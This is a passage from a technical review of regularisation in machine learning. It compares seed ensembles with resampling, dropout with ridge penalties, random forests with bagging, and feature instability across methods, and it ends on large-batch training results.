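A likely reason is that different seeds already make the networks disagree. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained networks with several seeds on each of many randomly reweighted copies of a data set, then split the disagreement between predictions into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the reweighting. The part due to reweighting was 11% as large as the part due to seeds for CIFAR-10, 30% for the much larger ImageNet, 37% for news articles, and 66% for a set of only 900 skin images.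 The reweighting kept every example, so the study did not test leaving points out, and it compared uncertainty rather than accuracy.

Resampling may be more useful when data are scarce. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared 50 networks trained on the same simulated labels with 50 trained on freshly drawn labels. With fewer than 5,000 training points, most of the variance in the predictions came from random variation in the labels, which an ensemble that varies only the seed does not capture.

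Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared ways of holding out data to decide when to stop training. Ensembles did worst when different examples were held out for each network, so that the networks trained on different data. This more recent result is harder to interpret because training also had to be stopped separately for each of those networks, and stopping separately gave worse results in the other ensembles too.

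None of this shows which kind of ensemble is more stable. If every network is trained on every point, then p = 1 and the stability theorem gives no guarantee. Edelhertz and colleagues found that subbagging made their neural network 14 times as stable and raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 59.0%, but they compared the ensemble with a single network. Averaging 500 networks trained on all the data with different seeds might have produced much of the same improvement.

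## Whether the penalty account holds for dropout in neural networks

Dropout trains a single model, so the theorems that equate ensembles with ridge regression do not cover it. For a linear model with squared error, however, dropout on the inputs adds a ridge-type penalty. This result holds only approximately for logistic regression. In deep networks, the penalty takes a different form and explains only part of dropout's effect.

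### The exact penalty in least squares

Suppose training keeps each feature of each example independently with probability q and divides the kept values by q. The division keeps the average input unchanged and has the same effect as multiplying the coefficients by q after training.

The prediction for example i is now random, with mean xᵢ·β. Its average squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the prediction. Feature j contributes xᵢⱼβⱼ/q with probability q and nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is xᵢⱼ²βⱼ²(1 − q)/q. The variances add because the masks are independent. Summing over the examples gives

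average loss = ‖y − Xβ‖² + ((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ sⱼβⱼ²,

where sⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ² is the sum of squares of feature j. The solution is β = (XᵀX + ((1 − q)/q)D)⁻¹Xᵀy, where D is a diagonal matrix of these sums.

In the rent example with size as the only feature, its sum of squares is 12. Dropout with q = 1/2 is therefore the same as ridge with λ = 12, and both give a coefficient of 1.08. The two methods differ when the model includes all four features.

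| Feature | Sum of squares | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 12 | Dropout, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 | 2.22 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Age | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Distance | 4 | −0.59 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Floor | 4 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Age is uncorrelated with the other features. Ridge cuts its coefficient to a quarter, while dropout cuts it to a half, because dropout penalises a feature in proportion to its sum of squares. For the same reason, recording floor area in square centimetres would change ridge's predictions but not dropout's. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe dropout in linear regression as ridge on normalised columns.

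The formula also gives the best q when the features are independent and have unit variance. Each sum of squares is then close to n, so dropout acts like ridge with λ = n(1 − q)/q. The best ridge penalty is λ = σ²d, and equating the two gives

q = 1/(1 + σ²γ).

With γ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the best q for dropout is 2/3, which gives a risk of 0.414. A very large feature-sampled ensemble has the same risk at q = 0.586, so the same q produces different amounts of shrinkage in the two methods.

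If there are 100 times as many points as features, the best q rises to 0.99. The dropout penalty grows with n, unlike the best ridge penalty. At q = 1/2, dropout halves the coefficients of uncorrelated features however much data there is.

Training draws one dropout mask at a time instead of averaging over all of them. In least squares, the average run still follows gradient descent on the averaged loss, as it does with minibatches drawn with replacement, and individual runs scatter around it. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there is little theory on dropout combined with stochastic gradient descent.

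### Logistic regression and rare features

Logistic regression predicts a probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) from the score z = x·β. The loss for an example with label y (0 or 1) is log(1 + exp(z)) − yz. Masking the features makes z random but leaves its mean unchanged, so the second term keeps the same average. The first term curves upwards, with second derivative P(1 − P), so its average rises by about half of P(1 − P) times the variance of the score. This gives Wager and colleagues' approximate penalty:

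((1 − q)/(2q)) Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²βⱼ².

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and 0.0099 at P = 0.99, so an uncertain example gets about 25 times as much weight as a confident one. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by shrinking coefficients or by making predictions more confident, whereas it can lower an ordinary ridge penalty only by shrinking coefficients.

The dropout penalty can favour features that are rare but informative. The word "unwatchable" appears in few film reviews, but it is strong evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In reviews without the word, xᵢⱼ is zero and its coefficient adds nothing to the penalty. In reviews with the word, the coefficient adds little if the prediction is confident. A ridge penalty is the same for a coefficient of a given size, however rarely the feature appears.

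Wager and colleagues mention in a footnote that dropout favours a rare feature only if other features support the same prediction when it appears, so that the prediction is confident. Suppose q = 1/2 and P = 0.99. If the whole score comes from one feature, hiding it returns the prediction to 0.5, and dropout raises the average loss by 0.337. If ten features contribute equally, the increase is only 0.016. The penalty is therefore smaller when the evidence is spread over several features, and a rare word that is the only clue in a review gets much less benefit.

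The approximate formula gives 0.105 and 0.010 for these two cases, so it is about three times too small when the score depends on one feature. Wager and colleagues also found that it tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions and overestimate it near P = 0.5. On a newsgroup classification task, the formula was accurate for most of training and became slightly less accurate as the model became highly confident.

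Wager and colleagues tested the argument about rare features on simulated data with 50 informative features and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The informative features came in five groups of ten, and each group was active in 4% of the examples, or only three of the 75 training examples. On test examples with an active group, dropout was 73% accurate and ridge 66%, with both methods tuned. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, because 80% of the examples contained no signal. All the features had the same expected sum of squares, so normalisation does not explain the difference. But the ten features in a group always appeared together and pointed the same way, which favours dropout.

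The penalty does not depend on the labels, so unlabelled examples can help estimate it. In six document-classification tasks, the approximate dropout penalty gave accuracy 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher than ridge, and adding unlabelled documents raised accuracy further in five of them. These experiments used the penalty formula instead of random masks, so they are a good test of the penalty but not of any effect of the noise.

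### Why hidden units change the penalty

Dropout usually acts on hidden units, whose values depend on weights that are themselves changing. Consider a network with one output and squared error, and apply dropout to its last hidden layer. The derivation for least squares still works if the activations hᵢₖ replace the features. The penalty becomes

((1 − q)/q) Σₖ uₖ² Σᵢ hᵢₖ²,

where uₖ is the outgoing weight of unit k. It depends on how much each unit contributes to the output, which involves both its incoming and its outgoing weights.

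A linear unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 multiplies its input by 6, as does a unit with weights of 6 and 1. Dropout penalises the two units equally because they contribute the same amount. A ridge penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 13 for the first unit and 37 for the second. A single ridge term on the weights therefore can't reproduce the dropout penalty exactly, even in this small network.

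*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* summarises related results for networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, averaging over the dropout masks leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) rather than a ridge penalty. This favours networks that combine their inputs in only a few independent ways.

### Separating the penalty from the noise

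In deep networks, dropout changes the average loss, as in the calculations above, and also makes each update noisier because training draws only one mask at a time. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, found a way to vary the noise without changing the average loss.

One experiment used k dropout masks per example in each update and averaged the resulting losses. The expected loss is the same for every k, but the variance due to the masks falls in proportion to 1/k. If dropout worked only through the expected loss, k should make no difference. The models were LSTMs, an older type of language model, trained on two small collections of text, Penn Treebank (about 890,000 words) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). Performance on held-out text got sharply worse as k increased, although with 32 masks the models still overfitted less than without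 dropout.

They then restored the noise. The difference between the gradients from two fresh masks has mean zero and twice the variance of the noise from one mask. With four masks per update, a quarter of the original variance remains, so they scaled the difference to supply the other three quarters. Performance returned to the level of ordinary dropout. This is strong evidence that the noise itself regularised these models, because the added term left the expected loss unchanged.

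Wei and colleagues also replaced dropout altogether. For each hidden layer, their approximation to the change in expected loss is proportional to

Σₖ hₖ² JₖᵀHJₖ.

Here Jₖ describes how the network's outputs respond to unit k, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For logistic regression with dropout on the inputs, the formula reduces to Wager and colleagues' penalty. In a language model, H gives the most weight to words with intermediate predicted probabilities.

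The table shows the best results on held-out text from Penn Treebank. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 100 equals that of a uniform guess among 100 words. Dropout hid 40% of the units (q = 0.6).

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Tuned ridge penalty | 112.0 |
| Tuned dropout penalty with H replaced by the identity | 108.8 |
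| Dropout penalty alone | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Dropout penalty plus matching noise | 73.0 |

The dropout penalty accounts for most of dropout's improvement without tuning, whereas ridge does little here even after tuning. Weighting all output words equally removes about two thirds of the penalty's benefit, so the weighting that corresponds to P(1 − P) in logistic regression matters a great deal. Adding noise closes the remaining gap between the penalty and dropout.

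The penalty's results closely match dropout's, but this does not show that the formula is exact. If it were exact, the penalty alone should have performed about as well as dropout with very many masks, but it did better than dropout with 32 masks. The formula leaves out part of the second derivative, and this omission may have made the penalty a slightly better regulariser than the expected loss it approximates.

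The noise mattered less with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words, a Transformer-XL model had a perplexity of 29.5 without regularisation and 23.4 with ordinary dropout. Four masks per update gave 23.1, so reducing the noise did no harm. The penalty formula alone gave 24.1. On a fifth of the data, two masks performed as well as one, and four raised the perplexity from 46.1 to 47.4. The penalty account fits the larger data set better, provided the penalty is derived from dropout and is not ridge.

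### Fitting a ridge penalty to trained networks

Another test is to work backwards from the trained weights to a penalty that could have produced them. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, their gradients must sum to zero. In the rent example with size alone, the gradient of the squared error at a coefficient of 1.08 is −26. A ridge penalty has gradient 2λβ, which equals 26 when λ = 12, so the calculation recovers the right penalty.

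With several weights, one ridge term usually cannot cancel the whole gradient. For the four-feature dropout solution in the table of rent coefficients, the best-fitting λ, 10.5, accounts for 92% of the squared length of the gradient. The remaining 8% arises because dropout penalises some features more than others.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 480 networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks had three or five hidden layers of 128 to 512 units, and dropout rates ranged from 0% to 50%. In the narrower networks, the fitted λ rose markedly at high dropout rates. In the wider networks, λ was generally smaller, and in some it stayed flat or fell as dropout increased. The ridge term explained only a small share of the squared gradient, so these trends describe only a small part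 of dropout's effect.

The estimation method seems to work. Rudoler and colleagues recovered penalties they had deliberately added to a network, except when these were very strong or very weak. They also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in least squares, and the step-size penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for full-batch gradient descent. The poor fit for dropout is therefore more likely to come from the choice of ridge than from a fault in the estimation.

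They then retrained ten of the networks from the same starting weights, with the fitted ridge penalties in place of dropout. The original networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and a dropout rate of 30%. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalties, and 97.86% with neither. All ten retrained networks did worse than the originals.

This shows that the fitted penalty is inadequate, but it is weak evidence against ridge in general. The fitted coefficients were only about one billionth, so using them was almost the same as using no penalty. All the networks classified every training image correctly, which usually leaves very little gradient for a penalty to explain at the end of training, even if dropout had a large effect earlier. A larger, tuned λ might have done better. Wei and colleagues did tune the ridge penalty in their language models, so their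 comparison is stronger evidence that ridge cannot replace dropout, though it concerns a different task.

### Dropout in single-pass language-model training

Developers of language models have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, write that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with 10% dropout, whereas the developers of newer open models such as LLaMA (2023) report no use of dropout.

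One reason for the change is that the largest models typically make only about one pass through their training data (*No Train No Gain*, 2023). A model trained on each text once has little opportunity to overfit it, so a penalty has little to correct but can still bias the result. In the least-squares formula, too, the best q approaches 1 as data become plentiful.

Liu and colleagues tested this directly by training BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%, and also tested 15% on the largest. All three models had the lowest held-out loss without dropout. The Pythia models trained without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions after further training.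 At 1.4 billion parameters, 15% dropout did less harm than 30%. Liu and colleagues plot the losses as curves and give no final figures, so it is hard to state precisely how much dropout raised the loss.

They also tried using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended to reduce underfitting. This too was worse than no dropout.

The training runs for the largest model were fairly short. Each batch held four sequences of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even 1.5 million steps, the longest duration Liu and colleagues mention, would amount to about 12 billion tokens, or fewer than nine per parameter. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 per parameter. Dropout slows learning, so short runs may make it look more harmful than it is. Still, the consistent results across three models are good evidence against dropout in single-pass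 training.

### Training on repeated data

Regularisation matters more when a model sees the same text many times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout in the first pass and increasing it as the data repeat.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as a ridge penalty does. They did not test dropout, although they expected it to help. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data raised the held-out loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

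After tuning, however, the loss fell steadily with model size, from about 3.8 to 3.5 on the fitted curve, which levels off at 3.43 as models grow. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 at 300 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, with 8 to 16 passes through the data.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that a tuned ridge penalty barely helped. The two studies differ in architecture, the amount of text and how the shrinkage enters the updates. Kim and colleagues also tuned the step size and the number of passes together with the weight decay, and found this necessary. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so neither study settles how dropout would compare with well-tuned weight decay in a current model.

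Kim and colleagues also averaged models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Together, three models of 300 million parameters had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of any size. In the linear theory, no ensemble beats the best ridge penalty, so this is another sign that the theory does not fully apply to networks. The figure of 3.43 is an extrapolation from four model sizes, but it varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

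### Removing a point or a feature

The experiments by Wager, Wei, Rudoler, Liu, Kim and their colleagues compared losses, accuracies or gradients. None of them deleted single training points or input features and retrained, so none measured instance or feature instability. *To Drop or Not to Drop* (2015) considers a related property, differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the distribution of a method's outputs. But its convergence results concern generalised linear models such as logistic regression.

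Liu and colleagues came closest in networks, by editing facts stored in a trained BERT. One editing method succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout, and another worked equally well in both models. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact. This might also help the network keep working after it loses a hidden unit, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. Editing a fact is also different from retraining without the text it was learned from.

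For least squares, the penalty is exact. With size as the only feature and q = 1/2, the dropout coefficient is always half the least-squares coefficient. Dropout therefore halves every change caused by deleting a flat and reduces the instance instability from 0.029 to 0.007. Ridge with λ = 12 gives the same coefficient on the full table, but its instance instability is 0.013.

Ridge and dropout can have identical coefficients and still react differently when a flat is removed, because this lowers the sum of squares and therefore the dropout penalty. Removing flat F changes the prediction by 0.08 under least squares, 0.18 under ridge and 0.04 under dropout.

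Dropout has no advantage over ridge when a duplicated feature disappears. With two identical size columns, dropout gives the same coefficients as ridge with λ = 12, and deleting one column and retraining lowers the prediction by the same amount under both methods. These figures do not carry over to a deep network, because retraining would also change the hidden activations that determine the penalty.

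## Whether the accounts hold for decision trees and real tabular data

Decision trees have no coefficients for a ridge penalty to shrink. Minipatch ensembles matched ridge regression on gene-expression data, but they averaged linear models, not trees. Some researchers still argue that random forests work because feature sampling shrinks their fit. Others attribute their success to patterns that only a forest finds, or to the smoothing from averaging. They disagree most about data with little noise.

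### Fresh features at every split

A regression tree repeatedly splits the training points in two, each time choosing the feature and threshold that minimise the squared error around the two groups' means. In each final group, called a leaf, the tree predicts the mean of the points. In the rent table, splitting the flats by size removes 93% of the squared error around the overall mean.

In a random forest, each split can use only a random share q of the features. Suppose the first draw is age and distance. The best available split separates A and D from the other flats by distance and removes only 2% of the error. But the tree draws features again at the next split, and if size is among them, the tree can separate B and C from E and F.

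The linear theory assumed that each model permanently lacks some features. A forest redraws the candidate features at each split, so a feature left out of one draw can be included in the next. With q = 1/3, a path of seven splits has a 94% chance of offering a given feature at least once. The tree also uses the labels to choose among the candidates. The linear formulas therefore do not apply to forests. The one-draw theorem on feature stability does not apply either, because it requires models that never had access to the deleted feature.

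With q = 1, every split considers every feature, and the forest reduces to ordinary bagging of trees. Comparing forests with bagging therefore isolates the effect of feature sampling.

### Shrinkage in the orthogonal case

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, start from a linear model with orthogonal features, where a feature's least-squares coefficient does not depend on which other features are in the model. If each fit uses a random share q of the features, the coefficient has its full value in a share q of the fits and is zero in the rest, so its average over many fits is q times the least-squares coefficient. If the squared values in each feature's column add up to s, ridge regression with λ = s(1 − q)/q gives the same coefficients.

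To get closer to a forest, they use forward selection, which at each step adds the feature that reduces the error most. Their randomised version considers only a new random subset of the features at each step and averages many such fits. If a feature is orthogonal to the others, this averaging multiplies its coefficient by the fraction of fits that selected it.

The table shows this calculation for four orthogonal features. Each fit selects two of them, and both kinds of sampling draw two features at a time.

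| Feature | No sampling | One draw per fit | Fresh draw at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Third | 0% | 50% | 44% |
| Weakest | 0% | 50% | 17% |

Fresh draws shrink the weak features most, whereas ridge would shrink all four equally if their columns had the same sum of squares. This difference fits the proof by Chen and colleagues that the analogy with ridge fails under greedy selection.

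Mentch and Zhou measure the flexibility of a fit by its degrees of freedom,

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for point i. For a linear fit this equals the total leverage. In simulations with three linear models and one non-linear one, forests with smaller q had fewer degrees of freedom at every tree size. In forward selection, bagging alone left the degrees of freedom almost unchanged, while sampling features lowered them. Mild row sampling and feature sampling had the same contrasting effects on total leverage in least squares.

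Randomised forward selection also predicted well. Mentch and Zhou compared it with the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets some coefficients to zero. In two sets of simulations, one with 10 features and 100 points and the other with 100 features and 500 points, only five features mattered. Randomised selection with q fixed at 0.33 predicted better than the lasso at every noise level in both sets. With 1,000 features and at most 100 points, a relaxed form of the lasso did substantially better than randomised selection when the signal was strong.

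### Noisy and clean data

A less flexible method should have an advantage when the labels are noisy and lose it when they are clean. Mentch and Zhou tested this at ten signal-to-noise ratios between 0.05 and 6 (the variance of the true function divided by the variance of the noise). At each ratio, they compared bagging with forests at q = 0.33 on 500 simulated data sets. As the ratio rose, the forests' advantage shrank until bagging overtook them, and the best q increased.

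In *When do Random Forests work?*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) repeated one of these experiments and separated bias from variance. The true function is smooth and depends on five features, each training set has 200 points, and the forest considers one random feature per split. In the table, the true function is scaled to have a variance of 1. The total error excludes the noise in the test labels, which even a perfect model could not predict.

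| Signal-to-noise ratio | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Bagging | 0.05 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| 0.05 | Forest | 0.12 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| 1 | Bagging | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1 | Forest | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Bagging | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Forest | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

At every noise level, sampling features cuts the variance by roughly half and more than doubles the squared bias. The forest does better on noisy data because almost all of the error there is variance. This supports the shrinkage argument, but the forest's advantage at a ratio of 0.05 has little practical value, because predicting the average training label for every point would beat both methods, with a total of about 1.1.

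The older explanation for the success of forests is that sampling features makes the trees less alike, so their errors cancel better. In this experiment, sampling features lowered the correlation between two trees from 0.12 to 0.07 in the noisiest data and from 0.14 to 0.05 in the cleanest. The correlation fell most in the cleanest data, where the forest lost, so decorrelation alone cannot explain when forests win.

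Mentch and Zhou also used 15 real data sets, with between 22 and 5,875 rows. They added noise to the labels, with a variance of up to half that of the original labels, and repeated each comparison 500 times. Random forests improved relative to bagging as the noise increased, apart from small temporary reversals in two data sets. But the plots show only changes relative to the original data, so they don't show which method was better before the noise was added.

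They conclude that forests do well in practice because real data are often noisy. This is an inference, since nobody knows the true signal-to-noise ratio of a real data set.

### Patterns that bagged trees miss

Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, doubt that lower flexibility is the whole explanation. They limited the number of leaves in bagged trees until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as a forest. The trimmed ensemble did no better than ordinary bagging at any noise level, whereas the forest did better on noisy data. Degrees of freedom therefore cannot explain the forest's advantage, at least for the two smooth functions they tested.

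They then looked for functions on which forests do better even with clean labels. Their simplest example has two features, both uniform between 0 and 1. The label is X₁ plus noise, with 1 subtracted when X₂ lies between 0.6 and 0.65. This band contains 5% of the points but accounts for about 36% of the variance of the true function.

A greedy tree finds the band late because isolating it takes two splits, and neither reduces the variance much alone. Splitting X₁ in the middle reduces the variance by 0.0625, while the best single split on X₂ reduces it by only 0.0038. Each further halving of X₁ removes a quarter as much as the one before, so even with unlimited data the tree would split on X₁ three times before splitting on X₂. With 500 training points, each group would by then contain about 62 points, with about three in the band. A forest that draws one of the two features at each split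 makes half of its splits on X₂, many of them near the tops of its trees.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, Liu and Mazumder found a test error of 0.046 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest, a reduction of 37%. Revelas and colleagues averaged over 500 training sets and got 0.044 and 0.032. They also report a difference of 37%, but they divide by the forest's error. Dividing by bagging's error, as Liu and Mazumder did, gives a reduction of 27%. Part of the discrepancy between the two studies may come from tree size, because Revelas and colleagues stopped splitting earlier. Still, the effect is large, and the forest had less than half the squared bias of bagging and half the variance.

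The two papers define bias differently. Revelas and colleagues average over training sets at each test point before squaring, whereas Liu and Mazumder average over test points first. Revelas and colleagues warn that the choice of definition can change whether an improvement counts as lower bias or lower variance. Both papers report that the forest has lower bias on the band function, so that result does not seem to depend on the definition.

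When Liu and Mazumder added two such bands to each of the smooth functions, forests beat bagging at every noise level, and by a wider margin when the labels were less noisy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, lowering q from 1 to 0.33 reduced both bias and variance. At a ratio of 0.042, noise hid the bands and lowering q only raised the bias.

It is unclear how often real data contain such patterns. Liu and Mazumder point to the success of forests in signal processing, where noise is low, and to an older benchmark in which forests beat bagging although both methods ranked cases well. But the lowest ranking score in that benchmark was 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of its data sets may have been fairly noisy.

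### Properties other than noise

Irrelevant features make small values of q risky. If five of 100 features are useful, a random draw of 33 features misses all five 13% of the time, and a draw of ten misses them 58% of the time. The tree then has to split on an irrelevant feature. Liu and Mazumder found that the value of q with the lowest bias rose when they added irrelevant features, and they recommend tuning q instead of using the usual default of one third.

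Revelas and colleagues held the signal-to-noise ratio at a moderate level and varied the features. Irrelevant features tended to favour bagging, as did features with many extreme values when the true function was non-linear. Correlated features favoured forests, presumably because a tree can split on a correlated feature when the draw leaves out the original. Forests then beat bagging even with irrelevant features present. If all the features are perfectly correlated, every candidate offers the same split and sampling has no effect. Noise level alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a forest will beat bagging.

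### Forests as adaptive smoothers

In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) treat a forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training labels. Each tree gives equal weight to the training points in the leaf where a new point falls, and the forest averages these weights over its trees. If the averaged weights are s₁, …, sₙ, the effective number of neighbours is 1/Σᵢ sᵢ². Suppose two trees have one flat per leaf, and a new flat falls in A's leaf in one tree and C's in the other. Each tree has one effective neighbour, so averaging them gives two, and the prediction is the mean of A's and C's rents, 3.5.

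This measure can distinguish between forests that have the same degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are linear in the fitted values, so averaging trees of the same kind cannot change them, even when it improves the predictions. In the extreme case where trees reproduce every training label, the degrees of freedom equal n for any q, yet Curth and colleagues found that forests of such trees differed in their errors on new data. More trees and smaller q gave more effective neighbours at new points, while each training point still had only itself as a neighbour.

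In a simulation with 500 training points and 50 trees, increasing the smoothing by lowering q first reduced the error on new data and then raised it, much as increasing the number of neighbours does in nearest-neighbour prediction.

Averaging can also reduce bias in the everyday sense, because an average of many step functions can follow a slope that a single tree of limited size cannot. Curth and colleagues argue that the usual statistical definition of bias misses this benefit. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) reports simulations in which forests had lower squared bias and lower variance than single trees. Both comparisons are with single trees, so they are better evidence for the benefit of averaging than for that of sampling features.

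All three accounts predict that sampling features helps when labels are very noisy. With clean labels, the shrinkage account predicts that bagging will overtake feature sampling, while Liu and Mazumder predict the opposite if the data contain patterns that greedy splits miss. The smoothing account implies that clean labels call for fewer neighbours, and so a larger q, but averaging can still help because averaged trees can represent functions that a single tree cannot. The experiments support each prediction on the functions chosen to illustrate it.

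### Feature stability with repeated draws

None of these comparisons involves deleting a feature and retraining the model. Ma and Sun study the effect of deleting a feature in randomised forward selection with orthogonal features. They measure the squared change in the vector of selection shares when one feature is removed, averaged over the choice of feature. This measure captures changes in which features the model uses, not how much its predictions change.

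Without sampling, deleting a selected feature brings in the next strongest one. Two entries of the vector change by 1, so the squared change is 2. Deleting an unselected feature changes nothing. If the model selects T of the d features, the average is 2T/d. With sampling, the bound is proportional to

T²/(d − 1) · q/(1 − q),

provided that T is not much larger than 1/q. Because the bound grows with T² and the baseline only with T, it guarantees an improvement only up to about T = (1 − q)/q.

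In the example with four features and two selections, enumerating all possible draws gives 0.38 for the randomised version, a clear improvement on the baseline of 1.0. But (1 − q)/q is 1 here, so the bound does not show an improvement at T = 2. In simulations, Ma and Sun found that sampling consistently made forward selection more stable, especially with small q, and also improved the coefficient estimates. The bound was close to the measured instability for small T and loosened as T grew.

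Their result for trees concerns a simplified forest that always splits a feature at the midpoint of its current range. From the candidate features that a tree has split least often on the path to the test point, it picks the one that reduces the error most. The measure is again a squared change in the choice of features, now along that path. If the true function is a sum of functions of single features and the features are uniformly distributed, a small change in these choices implies a small change in the expected prediction.

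At depth T, the bound for a very large forest is

q · A² / ((d − 1)(1 − q)), with A = 1 + (1 + √2) + … + (1 + √2)^(T−1).

The corresponding tree without feature sampling has an instability of 2T/d. The table compares the two for d = 100 and q = 0.1.

| Depth | Bound with feature sampling | Instability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

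The bound guarantees an improvement at depth 2 but not at depth 3. Considering fewer random features at each split helps only a little. Even with one feature out of 100, the bound is below the baseline only up to depth 4, and trees in practical forests are usually much deeper.

This limit comes from the proof, which allows for a worst case where the effect of a deleted feature grows by a factor of 1 + √2, or almost two and a half, at every split. The true instability could be well below 0.06 even when the upper bound is 0.096, so the table does not show that sampling destabilises deeper trees. In simulations of these forests, Ma and Sun found that stability improved as they added trees.

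The theorem also does not show that a forest is more stable than bagging when a feature disappears, because its baseline is a single greedy tree.

### Feature instability and the generalisation gap

Ma and Sun also asked whether feature instability helps predict the generalisation gap once instance instability is known. In their main random-forest experiment, feature instability explained a further 20 percentage points of the variation in the gap when the signal was concentrated and a further 44 when it was weak and spread out.

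They then repeated the analysis with six mixtures of these signals, four real data sets and three other methods. The other methods were single trees and two kinds of boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows how many percentage points feature instability added on the real data.

| Data set | Random forest | Single tree | AdaBoost | Gradient boosting |
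|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.7 | 21.2 | 29.5 | 11.4 |
| Computer activity | 8.7 | 20.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.0 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| House prices | 1.6 | 4.7 | 23.8 | 4.8 |

Feature instability added least for random forests on three of the four data sets. On the synthetic data, it added 15 points for forests with the weak, spread-out signal and 1 to 6 points with the other mixtures. These figures are far below those of the main experiment, but part of the drop may be measurement error, since the broader analysis used six runs per setting instead of 500.

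All these contributions are positive, but that is weak evidence because adding a variable to a least-squares regression never lowers the share of variance explained. Ma and Sun therefore replaced feature instability with random numbers or shuffled values. Feature instability added more than these replacements in all 320 averaged comparisons. For random forests, the margin was only about one percentage point on the abalone and house-price data, compared with eight or nine on the other two datasets.

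They also used partial mutual information, which can detect non-linear relationships that remain after accounting for instance instability. Feature instability again scored higher than noise in 319 of the 320 comparisons, and the exception was negligible. But for random forests on the abalone and house-price data, noise alone produced at least 90% of the measured value. The evidence that feature instability carries extra information is good for single trees and boosting, but weak for forests on some real data.

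These associations come from varying tree depth and other settings within each method. Deeper trees can change the gap as well as both instabilities, so the analysis does not show that making a forest less sensitive to its features would narrow its gap.

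## Whether minibatch noise still matters in large-scale training

Developers train almost all large neural networks on minibatches, and they usually prefer large batches because more machines can then share the work of each update. If the noise from small batches regularises, large batches save time but produce a worse model. Small batches often give better results when training repeats the same data, but much of this advantage comes from better optimisation. In single-pass training, there is little sign that the noise regularises at all.

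### The large-batch gap

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six classifiers with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They used batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data, and trained until the loss stopped improving. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs, along with sharpness, which is roughly the largest percentage rise in training loss they could find by changing the final weights very slightly.

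| Data and network | Accuracy, batch of 256 | Accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
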